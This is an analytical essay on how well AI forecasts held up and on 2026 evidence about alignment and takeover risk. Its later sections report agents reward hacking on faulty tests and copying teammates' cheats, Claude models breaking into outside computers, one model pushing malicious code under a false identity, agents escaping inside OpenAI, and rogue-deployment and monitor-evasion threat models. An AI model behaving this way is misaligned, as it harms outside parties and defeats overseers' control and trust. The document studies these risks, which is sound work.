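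The 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI analysed did better on benchmarks. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their forecast for a test of machine learning research was also almost exactly right. They underestimated scores on hacking (62% forecast, 82% actual) and computer use (60% forecast, 73% actual), and overestimated the score on fixing software bugs (88% forecast, 81% actual). Three-quarters of them put the chance that human-level AI would lead to something like extinction above 10%, so this worried group judged capabilities well. They expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, about half the real figure.

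### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, allows a more direct comparison between accuracy and worry. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about human extinction. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants worked through four stages over four months and could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

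Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that all this discussion did not materially change the views of either the experts or the less worried superforecasters.

By September 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes. For the scores AI reached on three benchmarks and its gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the experts' probabilities averaged 24.6% and the superforecasters' 9.7%. The gold medal surprised both groups most. Experts had given it a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

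The superforecasters did better on other topics, so over all 38 questions they and the experts were about equally accurate. For example, experts had expected direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air to reach 0.60 million tonnes a year by 2024, and superforecasters had expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The climate experts and the AI experts were mostly different people, so this doesn't show that anyone was optimistic about technology in general. Perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot from their own field, and AI happened to be the field where that was right.

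The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run risk estimates to trust. It sorted participants into four groups, from least to most accurate, and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. More accurate forecasters did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of AI risk.

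This is the most relevant result anyone has on whether accuracy carries over to catastrophe, but it is weaker than it sounds. Thirty-eight questions give a noisy measure of skill. Suppose only a quarter of the variation in scores came from lasting skill and the rest from luck. A true correlation of 0.30 between skill and worry would then show up as

0.30 × √0.25 = 0.15,

which is barely large enough to reach statistical significance with 169 people. A strong link would probably have shown up, whereas a moderate one could easily have stayed hidden. The scores also covered everything from bioweapons to hydrogen prices, and skill at forecasting AI might be more informative about AI risk.

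On the AI questions alone, the more worried group was also less surprised. This counts in favour of the worried experts, though someone who expected fast progress and no danger would have scored just as well. Individual participants also failed to beat a simple formula that extended current trends. Such a formula includes no opinion about takeover, so forecasters didn't need one to do well.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that human-level AI exists, and the experts gave 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* finds that both kinds of forecaster on its LEAP panel somewhat raised their expectations of AI's impact over the nine months to spring 2026. The institute also plans to identify the panellists who were most accurate about AI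 and examine their beliefs about other topics. That would be a better test than the tournament because it would select forecasters for their accuracy about AI.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over coding, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. The project included many figures in the story so that it could check them later. For each figure, it estimates the pace of actual progress relative to the story. If something takes 16 months instead of the story's 12, the pace is 75%.

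*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, put the overall pace of progress at about 65% of what AI 2027 had predicted. In August the AI Futures Project raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%. Todd considers that one of the best records of any forecast. Revenue grew faster than predicted. AI 2027 had the leading company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

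The writers graded themselves, and several of their choices affect the result. They got the February figure by averaging categories of prediction, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and they thought counting each prediction equally would give that subject too much weight. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking their median 84%. In August they dropped some forecasts whose dates had passed. One was that the score on a software benchmark would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model got 74.5%. The improvement since February therefore comes partly from leaving out a clear miss, although they also dropped some forecasts about computing power, which had mostly been on pace.

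They judged their forecast of how much AI speeds up AI research more harshly. They concluded that they had overestimated the speed-up at the start of the story, and that by the end of 2025 it had only reached about the level they once thought it had at the start. This error matters more than most of the others because the rest of the story depends on that speed-up.

*AI 2027* also described the path its writers thought most likely rather than their median forecast, which was slower. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead writer, moved his median date for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. If progress ran at 75% of the scenario's pace, full coding automation would arrive in mid-2027.

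The story did worse on politics. It had China merging its AI projects and concentrating its computing power by mid-2026, which has not happened. It also had the leading company secure against criminal hacking groups by then. The writers doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI deserve that rating, because neither is yet secure against today's AI agents, though they think the files containing the models may be better protected. Their largest numerical error was in the share of Americans who would name AI as a top national problem. The 421 survey respondents had overestimated that share, expecting 2% when it was about 0.6%.

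Kokotajlo's older forecasts show the same split. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews his 2021 essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that language models would become chatbots, then write out their reasoning, then act as agents. He was also about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024. But he predicted a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate ideological versions. He admits he "basically missed" on the propaganda.

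This is evidence from one person about how far forecasting skill carries over between subjects, which none of the laboratory studies provided. Kokotajlo's skill carried over from chatbots to agents, but hardly at all from agents to politics. Takeover depends partly on what governments and companies do, so forecasting it requires predictions of the kind Kokotajlo has been worse at. Nardo also credits these forecasters with predicting misalignment, but none of the successes Nardo lists is about whether an AI has the aims its developers intended.

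### Worried people who expected slow progress

Some of the people most concerned about AI misjudged how fast it would advance. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra wrote a report for Open Philanthropy on when transformative AI would arrive. The report estimated a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

The method was simple in outline. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, using several guesses based on biology, such as the computing power of a human brain. She then estimated how fast effective computation was growing. This is the amount of computation that developers can afford, multiplied by how efficiently their algorithms use it. The number of years needed is then

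years = log(required growth) / log(growth per year).

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that effective computation grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, whereas Cotra's assumptions implied 3.6. If AI needed a trillion times more than it had in 2020, reaching that level would take about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

Most of the error came from Cotra's assumption that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. She relied mainly on a single study of image recognition, where the easy improvements had already happened, and adjusted its result downwards. She had warned readers that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. The rest of the model held up well, including the forecast of enormous spending on data centres.

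A reader of Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had produced the 2050s date, because a much earlier one would have sounded absurd. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, replied that Cotra had used the only recent study, which left little room to steer the answer. The reader pointed out that Cotra later shortened her timeline by changing five other things in the model. This shows that the answer could have been steered, but not that anyone did so.

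According to a commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* who had some inside knowledge, Open Philanthropy's view around 2020 was roughly a median AI timeline of 30 years and a 10% chance of "utter AI ruin". So it was possible to fear AI without expecting it soon, and one of the main funders of safety research had a timeline that now looks about twenty years too long.

### The sudden jump

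Another early prediction was that AI would pass through the range of human ability almost at once. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve itself would probably make a huge jump in ability in weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

AI's progress past human ability has so far taken years: it passed people at some tasks long ago, reached their level at others more recently, and still does worse at some. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds only two sharp bends in the trends, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one in the length of tasks AI can complete around 2024. Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late a forecast, but he had also expected some new kind of AI to make Cotra's calculation obsolete. None has, and the progress that showed 2050 was too late came from the kind of AI Cotra had been measuring.

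This failed prediction is more directly relevant to the danger than any of the correct ones. If AI improves in small steps, developers can see a weak model misbehave and correct the next one, which weakens the argument that they will get only one try. The argument still has some force, because a model with the wrong aims could pass them on without a sudden leap if developers used it to help train its successor.

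A defender of the sudden jump can also say that it was not due yet, since it begins only once AI does most AI research. That is a fair reading of the theory, but it makes the theory harder to test. Suppose a believer in the jump would have given smooth progress up to 2026 a probability of 0.70, and someone who expected gradual improvement throughout would have given it 0.95. An observer who started at even odds should then lower their credence in the jump only to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.95), or about 0.42. Smooth progress is much stronger evidence against a version in which any AI near human level would surpass it within weeks.

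### Economic predictions from both sides

Enthusiasts have often expected AI to change ordinary work sooner than it did. In September 2026, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), the AI Forecast Ledger's anonymous tracker of well-known predictions, listed five settled forecasts. Only the forecast of an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The other four were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that agents would join the workforce in 2025, that AI would soon write 90% of code, and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

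The tracker's success rate of one in five looks bad beside Todd's finding that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Part of the difference is that the tracker selects the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest. It also marks a forecast as a miss whether the event comes six months late or never. By that standard, the researchers who answered 2054 and a leader who was a year too early count equally as misses.

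The deadlines for some of AI leaders' boldest predictions are only now arriving. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government to expect systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's post *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* was sceptical. AI has now done mathematics of that standard, but it is much less clear that it has done comparable work in other fields, such as biology.

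A forecast's grade can go out of date within months, as happened with AI revenue. In spring 2026, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* judged AI revenue to be well behind the $100 billion a year that Leopold Aschenbrenner had sketched in 2024. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $100 billion a year.

Sceptics' predictions should be checked too. *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* (Luu, 2026) examines the predictions of the writer Luu has most often seen people cite against AI. In a November 2024 talk, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that companies like Google and Microsoft were forcing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow.

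| Company | Revenue in 2023 | Revenue in 2025 | Growth in the first half of 2026, on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $135 billion | $201 billion | 30% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $307 billion | $403 billion | 23% |
| Microsoft | $228 billion | $305 billion | 18% |

Luu thinks Zitron's reasoning was as bad as his prediction. For Meta, Zitron cited a fall in Facebook users, apparently using figures from an outside tracking service that are too imprecise to show such a fall. For Google, he blamed an executive for damaging the search engine, but that damage would not have stopped YouTube or the cloud business from growing.

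Luu is grading other people's forecasts, and he discloses that he holds ordinary index funds and a few start-up investments and doesn't work at an AI company. He used to work at Google. His earlier study of famous futurists found them mostly wrong, so he doesn't always side with enthusiasts. But growing revenue at three large companies does not show that their AI spending will pay off. Meta's operating profit rose only 10% in the first half of 2026, while its revenue rose 30%. The narrower complaint that AI costs too much for what it earns could still be right even though the claim about dying companies failed.

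### Speed does not separate hope from fear

These results count heavily against anyone who was confident that AI would progress slowly, but they do much less to distinguish among people who expected fast progress. Anthropic took its forecast of Nobel-level AI from Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is mostly about the good that AI could do. Kokotajlo expected a similar speed but feared the outcome. The missed forecasts of fast progress don't distinguish the hopeful from the fearful either, since both set dates that were too early.

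The results can still slightly strengthen the case for fearing AI, because of which worldviews they count against. Suppose an observer had divided their credence among four worldviews as shown below, and gave the progress that occurred a probability of 0.6 under each fast view and 0.1 under each slow one.

| Worldview | Who held something like it | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
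| Fast and fearful | AI Futures Project | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Fast and hopeful | Many AI company leaders | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Slow and fearful | Open Philanthropy around 2020 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Slow and unworried | Many superforecasters | 0.40 | 0.13 |

The combined credence in the two fearful views rises from 0.40 to 0.47. It rises only because the observer started with more credence in the last row than in the row above it. If the observer had thought the two slow views equally likely, the fearful share would not have changed. The two fast views are equally likely both before and after the update.

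## Tests and incidents that bear on alignment and takeover

Hopeful and fearful forecasters both expected fast progress, so choosing between them requires evidence about how AI systems behave. Researchers have measured how often AI agents break explicit rules, and in 2026 agents made by OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outsiders' computers.

### Means, motive and opportunity

Tests and incidents can bear on whether AI systems can do serious damage, whether they tend to pursue aims nobody gave them, or whether people could stop them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* calls these means, motive and opportunity. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out whether agents inside those companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission.

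METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one that could withstand strong security and monitoring. It expected agents to become substantially more capable of this within months. Companies could quietly leave the exercise before approving the release of their information, and METR says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor very relevant. The published findings may therefore be slightly too favorable to the companies.

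The growth forecast is about means, and the claim that alignment is hard is mostly about motive. Opportunity depends on monitoring, computer security and how careful developers are. If a model breaks into a network because a tester told it to, the test shows that the model has the means but not that it has aims of its own.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The largest controlled study of motive so far is about cheating on programming tasks. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, with every design fixed in advance. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or they could cheat,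 against their instructions, by writing code specifically to pass the faulty test.

Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Vaid then let agents see a record of their teammates' work, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. One accepted cheat was enough to change the behaviour of several models:

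| Model | No accepted cheats in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

Luna's cheating rate of 44% is far above the 7% for agents working alone, probably because agents in teams were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a separate experiment, adding that sentence to the instructions raised cheating from 4 of 68 agents to 30 of 68 when no teammate had cheated yet.

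Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one marked as rejected. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and other agents 2%. Warnings from honest agents held the cheating rate to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

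The cheating did not always last. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on their next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. But the difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

Vaid suggests that agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, or may copy it because it is the only working example of code that passes. Neither explanation requires an agent to have aims of its own, so the study is not evidence that these models have hidden long-term goals. It does show that they often fail to follow their instructions, which is a failure of alignment. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

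The results may matter more for opportunity. Many plans for controlling AI use agents to check other agents, and these plans work best if the agents fail independently. Suppose three agents work on a problem, and each has a 7% chance of cheating. If they are independent, the probability that all three cheat is 0.07³, or about 0.03%. If the other two see the first agent's cheat accepted and each copies it 94% of the time, the probability is

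0.07 × 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.062,

which is about 180 times higher.

### Evidence that models behave well

One model in Vaid's study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This is impressive, but a model that cheated 3.5% of the time would still have a 5% chance of never cheating in 84 cases.

Earlier Claude models did worse on other tests. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on 35% of impossible coding tasks, even when told to report the problem instead. Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Because the tests differed, these results don't prove that Claude has improved, but they make it hard to argue that Anthropic had solved the problem in its earlier models.

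People who expect alignment to be easy think models have become better at doing what their developers intend, even as developers have made much more use of training that rewards good results. They see this as evidence against an old worry that such training would teach AI to value the reward, or something correlated with it, instead of what people wanted.

The optimists also reinterpret some alarming experiments. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gave a language model the role of a stock trader under pressure, and the model traded on inside information. The optimists reply that the simulated colleagues practically hinted that it should. When the researchers changed the instructions to strongly discourage such trades, the rate fell almost to 0%, and when they strongly encouraged them, it rose almost to 100%. This suggests that the model was trying to work out what its employers wanted.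 But Vaid's agents were clearly told not to cheat, and most of them ignored the instruction once a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

In another study that optimists cite, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained a detector to recognise lies from a model's internal activity, then used it to reward the model for honesty, and lies fell from 25% to 5%. But training against a detector can also teach a model to hide bad behaviour, as Baker and colleagues (2025) found with a monitor that read a model's reasoning. A drop in detected misbehaviour is therefore good news only if the detector still works after the training.

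*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues more broadly that good behaviour carries over to new situations. Models that learn to follow instructions when answering questions in English also follow them in other languages and when programming. MIRI's favourite comparison is with evolution, which shaped people to have children, yet people invented contraception. The essay replies that most people still want children, so that tendency carried over quite well. But birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most rich countries, so how reassuring the comparison is depends on how large a departure from an AI's intended aims people could survive.

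### Agents that attacked real systems

In 2026, researchers also learned about misbehaviour that nobody had set out to test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

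Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of these four incidents. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. An automated filter picked out the 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude itself reviewed those. The search is good evidence that such incidents were rare, but it doesn't show how often Claude would attack someone if it could, because most of the transcripts probably gave it no chance to.

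A separate case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went outside the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. In this case, AISI had deliberately provided internet access. In both sets of incidents, the testers had also switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI ran seven models 122 times in all. The only other run with such actions involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

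In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software maintained by a real developer who had nothing to do with the exercise. After someone warned that the code was malicious, it kept trying under a false identity. Nobody accepted the code, and AISI found no real harm.

Anthropic at first seemed to blame the configuration mistake for its own four incidents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a criticism that the company told Congress the incidents were not evidence of "misaligned goals" and later retreated from that claim. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) acknowledged two alignment problems as well as a security failure. The models had engaged in motivated reasoning and had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

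This second explanation seems right. The mistake explains how Claude could reach real computers, but not why Mythos 5 went on deceiving people in AISI's exercise, where the internet access was intentional. An error in some of AISI's exercises also put the intended route to the solution off limits, and Mythos 5 tried that route anyway in 7 of 10 such runs. Vaid's agents faced a similar problem, because they could not pass every test without cheating.

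In each of these cases, the AI kept pursuing an assigned task after the permitted ways of completing it had failed. MIRI predicts that capable AI will keep steering towards a target despite obstacles, so the incidents give that premise some support. They give much less support to MIRI's claim that the target will be one people never intended, because the testers had set the target.

The incidents at OpenAI were larger. Yudkowsky and colleagues report that agents began breaking loose inside the company in May, reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. They also say that swarms of agents cooperated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. Gaining resources and internet access goes beyond any single task, so this is closer to the behaviour MIRI warned about. But the agents may have sought resources only to finish their assigned work, and Yudkowsky, as a critic of OpenAI,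 is not an ideal source on what they were doing.

Newer models did much better than Mythos 5 when Anthropic and AISI investigated further. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the test. Good behaviour would be likely under either explanation, so it is weak evidence for one over the other. A better test would compare how the same model behaves when it thinks it is being tested and when it doesn't.

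### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a long assessment of the danger from its own models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, the company had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes an argument with several layers. It first claims that the models probably can't do much harm covertly. It then argues that the known alignment problems are unlikely to cause great harm, that severe hidden ones are very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. If every layer were strong, the conclusion could hold even without one of them.

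METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put much less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the publication process.

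METR had reached similar verdicts before. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because of the model's limited abilities. METR (May 2026) also reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the company's evidence was inadequate but agreed with the conclusion because later evidence showed the model couldn't do the research.

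It is reasonable to call a system safe because it is too weak to do much damage. But that reason gets weaker every time developers release a more capable system. Suppose an observer gives AI systems a 0.05 probability of having the means to take over, a 0.10 probability of trying if they have the means, and a 0.40 probability of succeeding if they try. The risk is

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.002.

If progress raises the first figure to 0.90 and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 0.036, 18 times higher. The observer then loses their main reason for thinking the risk was low.

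This is the most direct link between the headline prediction and takeover. Anyone who still argues that the risk is low will need evidence that the second or third figure is small, and METR found this the weaker part of Anthropic's case. Some evidence about the third comes from METR (2026), which judged in June that the models of the time would find it very hard to defeat the companies' monitoring. That judgment also depends on the models' limits, so the three figures are unlikely to change independently. More capable models could be harder to stop, though they might also be better at understanding and following instructions.

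The limits may already be weakening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Getting it right the first time

Yudkowsky and Soares think that no test on present systems can settle what people most need to know, which is whether alignment methods will work once AI could overpower humanity. Until then, developers can observe a failure, learn from it and try again. A failure after that point might leave nobody to learn from it, so developers would have to rely on methods they could test only beforehand.

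They compare this to deciding whether to make a colleague called Bob the dictator of a country. If Bob were first made the pretend dictator of a town, he would know that the townspeople were watching and could remove him, so his good behaviour there would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Developers could try to make an AI believe that it had a real chance to take over. But to know whether its reaction was realistic, they would need a theory of how its mind works and how that mind will change as the AI becomes more capable, and nobody has tested such a theory under the conditions that matter.

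This argument does not require the sudden jump in ability that Yudkowsky once expected. An AI that becomes powerful slowly will still eventually be able to do something it could not do before. Slow progress gives developers more chances to learn beforehand, but it doesn't let them repeat the final test.

Critics accept that the two situations differ but doubt that the difference must be fatal, since a machine that works in America usually works in Australia too. They also think the story about Bob leaves out the stages by which AI systems gain responsibility. Companies are giving these systems the work of an intern, then a junior employee, then a manager, with many systems doing each job. If the systems had dangerous aims, some would presumably reveal them early, just as they make mistakes in other work. For a takeover to come without warning, a system would have to hide its aims perfectly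 and be willing to wait, perhaps leaving the takeover to a later model.

The incidents of 2026 support the critics on this point, since AI systems did misbehave visibly long before they could take over. But early warnings help only if developers respond to them well. Developers will train away the misbehaviour their tests reveal, so what remains will tend to be the kind their tests miss. One critic of MIRI concedes that people might explain away a series of failures and still end up in disaster. Humanity would then have missed many chances, which is a different problem from having only one.

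The critics' other main reply is that weaker AI can help align stronger AI. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* explains how agents that can manage only year-long research tasks might train a successor for two-year tasks. Many of the weaker agents could grade the successor's work together. They could also ask it hard forecasting questions about past events while withholding the answers, which would let them check work they couldn't have done themselves.

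A long chain of successors could fail even if each step is fairly safe. If each generation has a 95% chance of aligning the next, independently of the others, the chance of getting through 20 generations is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% it is about 82%. On the essay's view, the steps would not be independent, because a model that mostly follows instructions will help to build one that follows them better, so errors would shrink from one generation to the next.

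A central disagreement is therefore whether errors shrink or accumulate. A commenter on the essay points out that Claude still cheats on one-hour programming tasks, even though software can detect some kinds of cheating there. Vaid's results also raise the concern that agents grading one another might pick up the same bad habit. But Claude Opus 5.5 resisted that pressure completely, so developers may be able to fix the problem.

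### Expected evidence must balance

If misbehaviour would make an observer more confident that alignment is hard, good behaviour has to make them less confident. This follows from the rules of probability. Let A be the claim that alignment is hard and M the event that a model misbehaves in a certain test. Then

P(A) = P(M) × P(A | M) + P(not M) × P(A | not M).

The observer's present credence is an average of the two credences they might have after the test. If one is higher than the present credence, the other must be lower. In 2007, Yudkowsky called this rule the conservation of expected evidence.

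The two changes can differ in size. The table shows three observers who all start with a credence of 0.40 that alignment is hard.

| What the observer expects | P(M) if hard | P(M) if not hard | Credence after misbehaviour | Credence after good behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour is common | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Misbehaviour is rare | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Weak systems are uninformative | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

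On a strict reading of the argument about Bob, Yudkowsky and Soares belong in the bottom row, where a chatbot's behaviour can't count for or against the claim that alignment is hard. Their case then has to rest on the theoretical argument, as most of it already does. They could still cite the incidents as evidence about something else, such as how carelessly companies test their models.

Failing an easy test can be more informative than passing one, but only for someone in the middle row, who thought such failures unlikely. Some pessimists argue that if developers can't stop a model from cheating on a programming task, we shouldn't trust them with a superintelligence. A pessimist who expected such failures belongs in the top row. That person should become only a little more confident when a model misbehaves, but much less confident when one behaves well.

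Even in the middle row, ten independent tests without misbehaviour would lower the observer's credence from 0.40 to 0.20. A pessimist may object that the tests aren't independent, because a model that recognises one test may recognise them all. This objection is serious, and AISI's uncertainty about the newer models gives it some support. But a model's belief that it is in a test could also explain some bad behaviour, so the same pessimist should be careful with Anthropic's four incidents, in which Claude's instructions described the targets as simulated.

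Optimists can break the rule just as easily. Someone who counts Claude's 84 honest reports as evidence that alignment is easy has to count the cheating by the OpenAI models as evidence against it. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts is reassuring only to the extent that fifty more incidents would have been alarming. An optimist who blames every failure on a configuration mistake should also credit the configuration, not the model, when nothing goes wrong.

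### What should change each side's mind

Since both sides can protect their views with extra assumptions, it would help if they said in advance which results would count against them.

A pessimist should become less confident if alignment methods keep working as models get stronger, especially if developers predicted the results beforehand and no new kinds of failure appear. Good behaviour should also count when a model has a real opportunity to cause harm and shows no sign of suspecting a test. Researchers could train hidden aims into some models and ask other teams to find those aims without telling them which models have them. If the teams nearly always succeeded, and kept succeeding as models became more capable, it would be harder to argue that dangerous aims will escape notice. None of this would reproduce the final test, but a pessimist who says that only the final test could count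 is in the bottom row of the table.

An optimist should become less confident if a serious kind of misbehaviour appears in a strong model without any warning from weaker ones, because the critics' reply to MIRI depends on such warnings. An optimist should also become less confident if training repeatedly hides bad behaviour instead of removing it, if models seek power in ways that serve no task anyone gave them, or if training keeps failing on easy cases. For example, if companies are trying hard to stop models from cheating on coding tasks and the rate stays well above zero for several more generations, it will be difficult to argue that ordinary methods are enough.

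By these standards, the record so far is mixed. Mythos 5 behaved more aggressively than any other model in AISI's comparison, which counts against the idea that more capable models automatically behave better. Its successors behaved better, which counts in favour of ordinary alignment training, unless they did so only because they recognised the test. METR tentatively planned a repeat of its study of rogue deployments for late 2026. If METR finds that agents have become able to make such deployments robust but are no more inclined to start them, an observer should raise their estimate of takeover risk and leave their view of alignment roughly unchanged.

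## Whether a correct forecast supports the recommended policies

Someone who now takes AI takeover more seriously has a stronger reason to want something done about it, but not yet a reason to prefer one policy to another. That choice depends on whether a policy would work, what it would cost, whether rivals would comply, and how people value the harms and benefits, and fast growth alone doesn't settle any of these questions.

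### What a policy is worth

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units and a policy costs 1. The policy's expected benefit is

benefit = risk × share of the risk removed × 100.

For the observer in the earlier example, news of fast growth raised the unconditional risk from 0.03 to 0.10.

| Share of the risk the policy removes | Benefit at a risk of 0.03 | Benefit at a risk of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
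| One fifth | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| One twentieth | 0.15 | 0.5 |

The first policy becomes worthwhile, but the second still costs twice what it is worth. Before the news, a policy had to remove at least a third of the risk to be worth its cost, and now it has to remove at least a tenth. The observer has to study a particular policy to find out whether it removes that much.

Now suppose the first policy removes a fifth of the risk if rivals adopt it too, and otherwise does nothing. It is then worth adopting only if the chance that they do is above 50%. If a careless rival that didn't adopt it would take the lead and raise the risk by a twentieth, the chance has to be above 60%.

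The figure of 100 is a value judgment. Someone who also counts the people who would otherwise have been born might put the loss at 10,000, and then even the weaker policy is worth 50. But on the same scale, a policy that accidentally raised the risk by one percentage point would do 100 units of harm. People who think extinction is incomparably bad therefore have more reason than anyone to check that the policies they favour won't increase the risk. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases soon might put the harm of slowing it down at 3, and reject both policies.

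### When the worldview is wrong and the policy is right

London's sewers stopped cholera although most of the officials who supported them believed that bad air caused the disease. An AI policy could likewise succeed even if its supporters' main reason for it is mistaken. Suppose the probability of takeover is only 0.001 and takeover would do 100 units of damage, while ordinary AI failures, such as a faulty agent shutting down a power grid, will do an expected 6 units. A policy that costs 1 unit and cuts both risks by a fifth would prevent an expected 0.02 units of damage from takeover and 1.2 from ordinary failures. Because the second benefit alone exceeds the cost, it would be a mistake to reject the policy on the grounds that takeover is far-fetched.

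Advocates sometimes make this argument themselves. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty for a worldwide halt, MIRI staff Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out that a halt would also help against mass unemployment, misuse and destabilising military uses of AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want limits for a different reason. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, they want companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. Their argument depends on AI becoming very capable, but not on alignment being hard.

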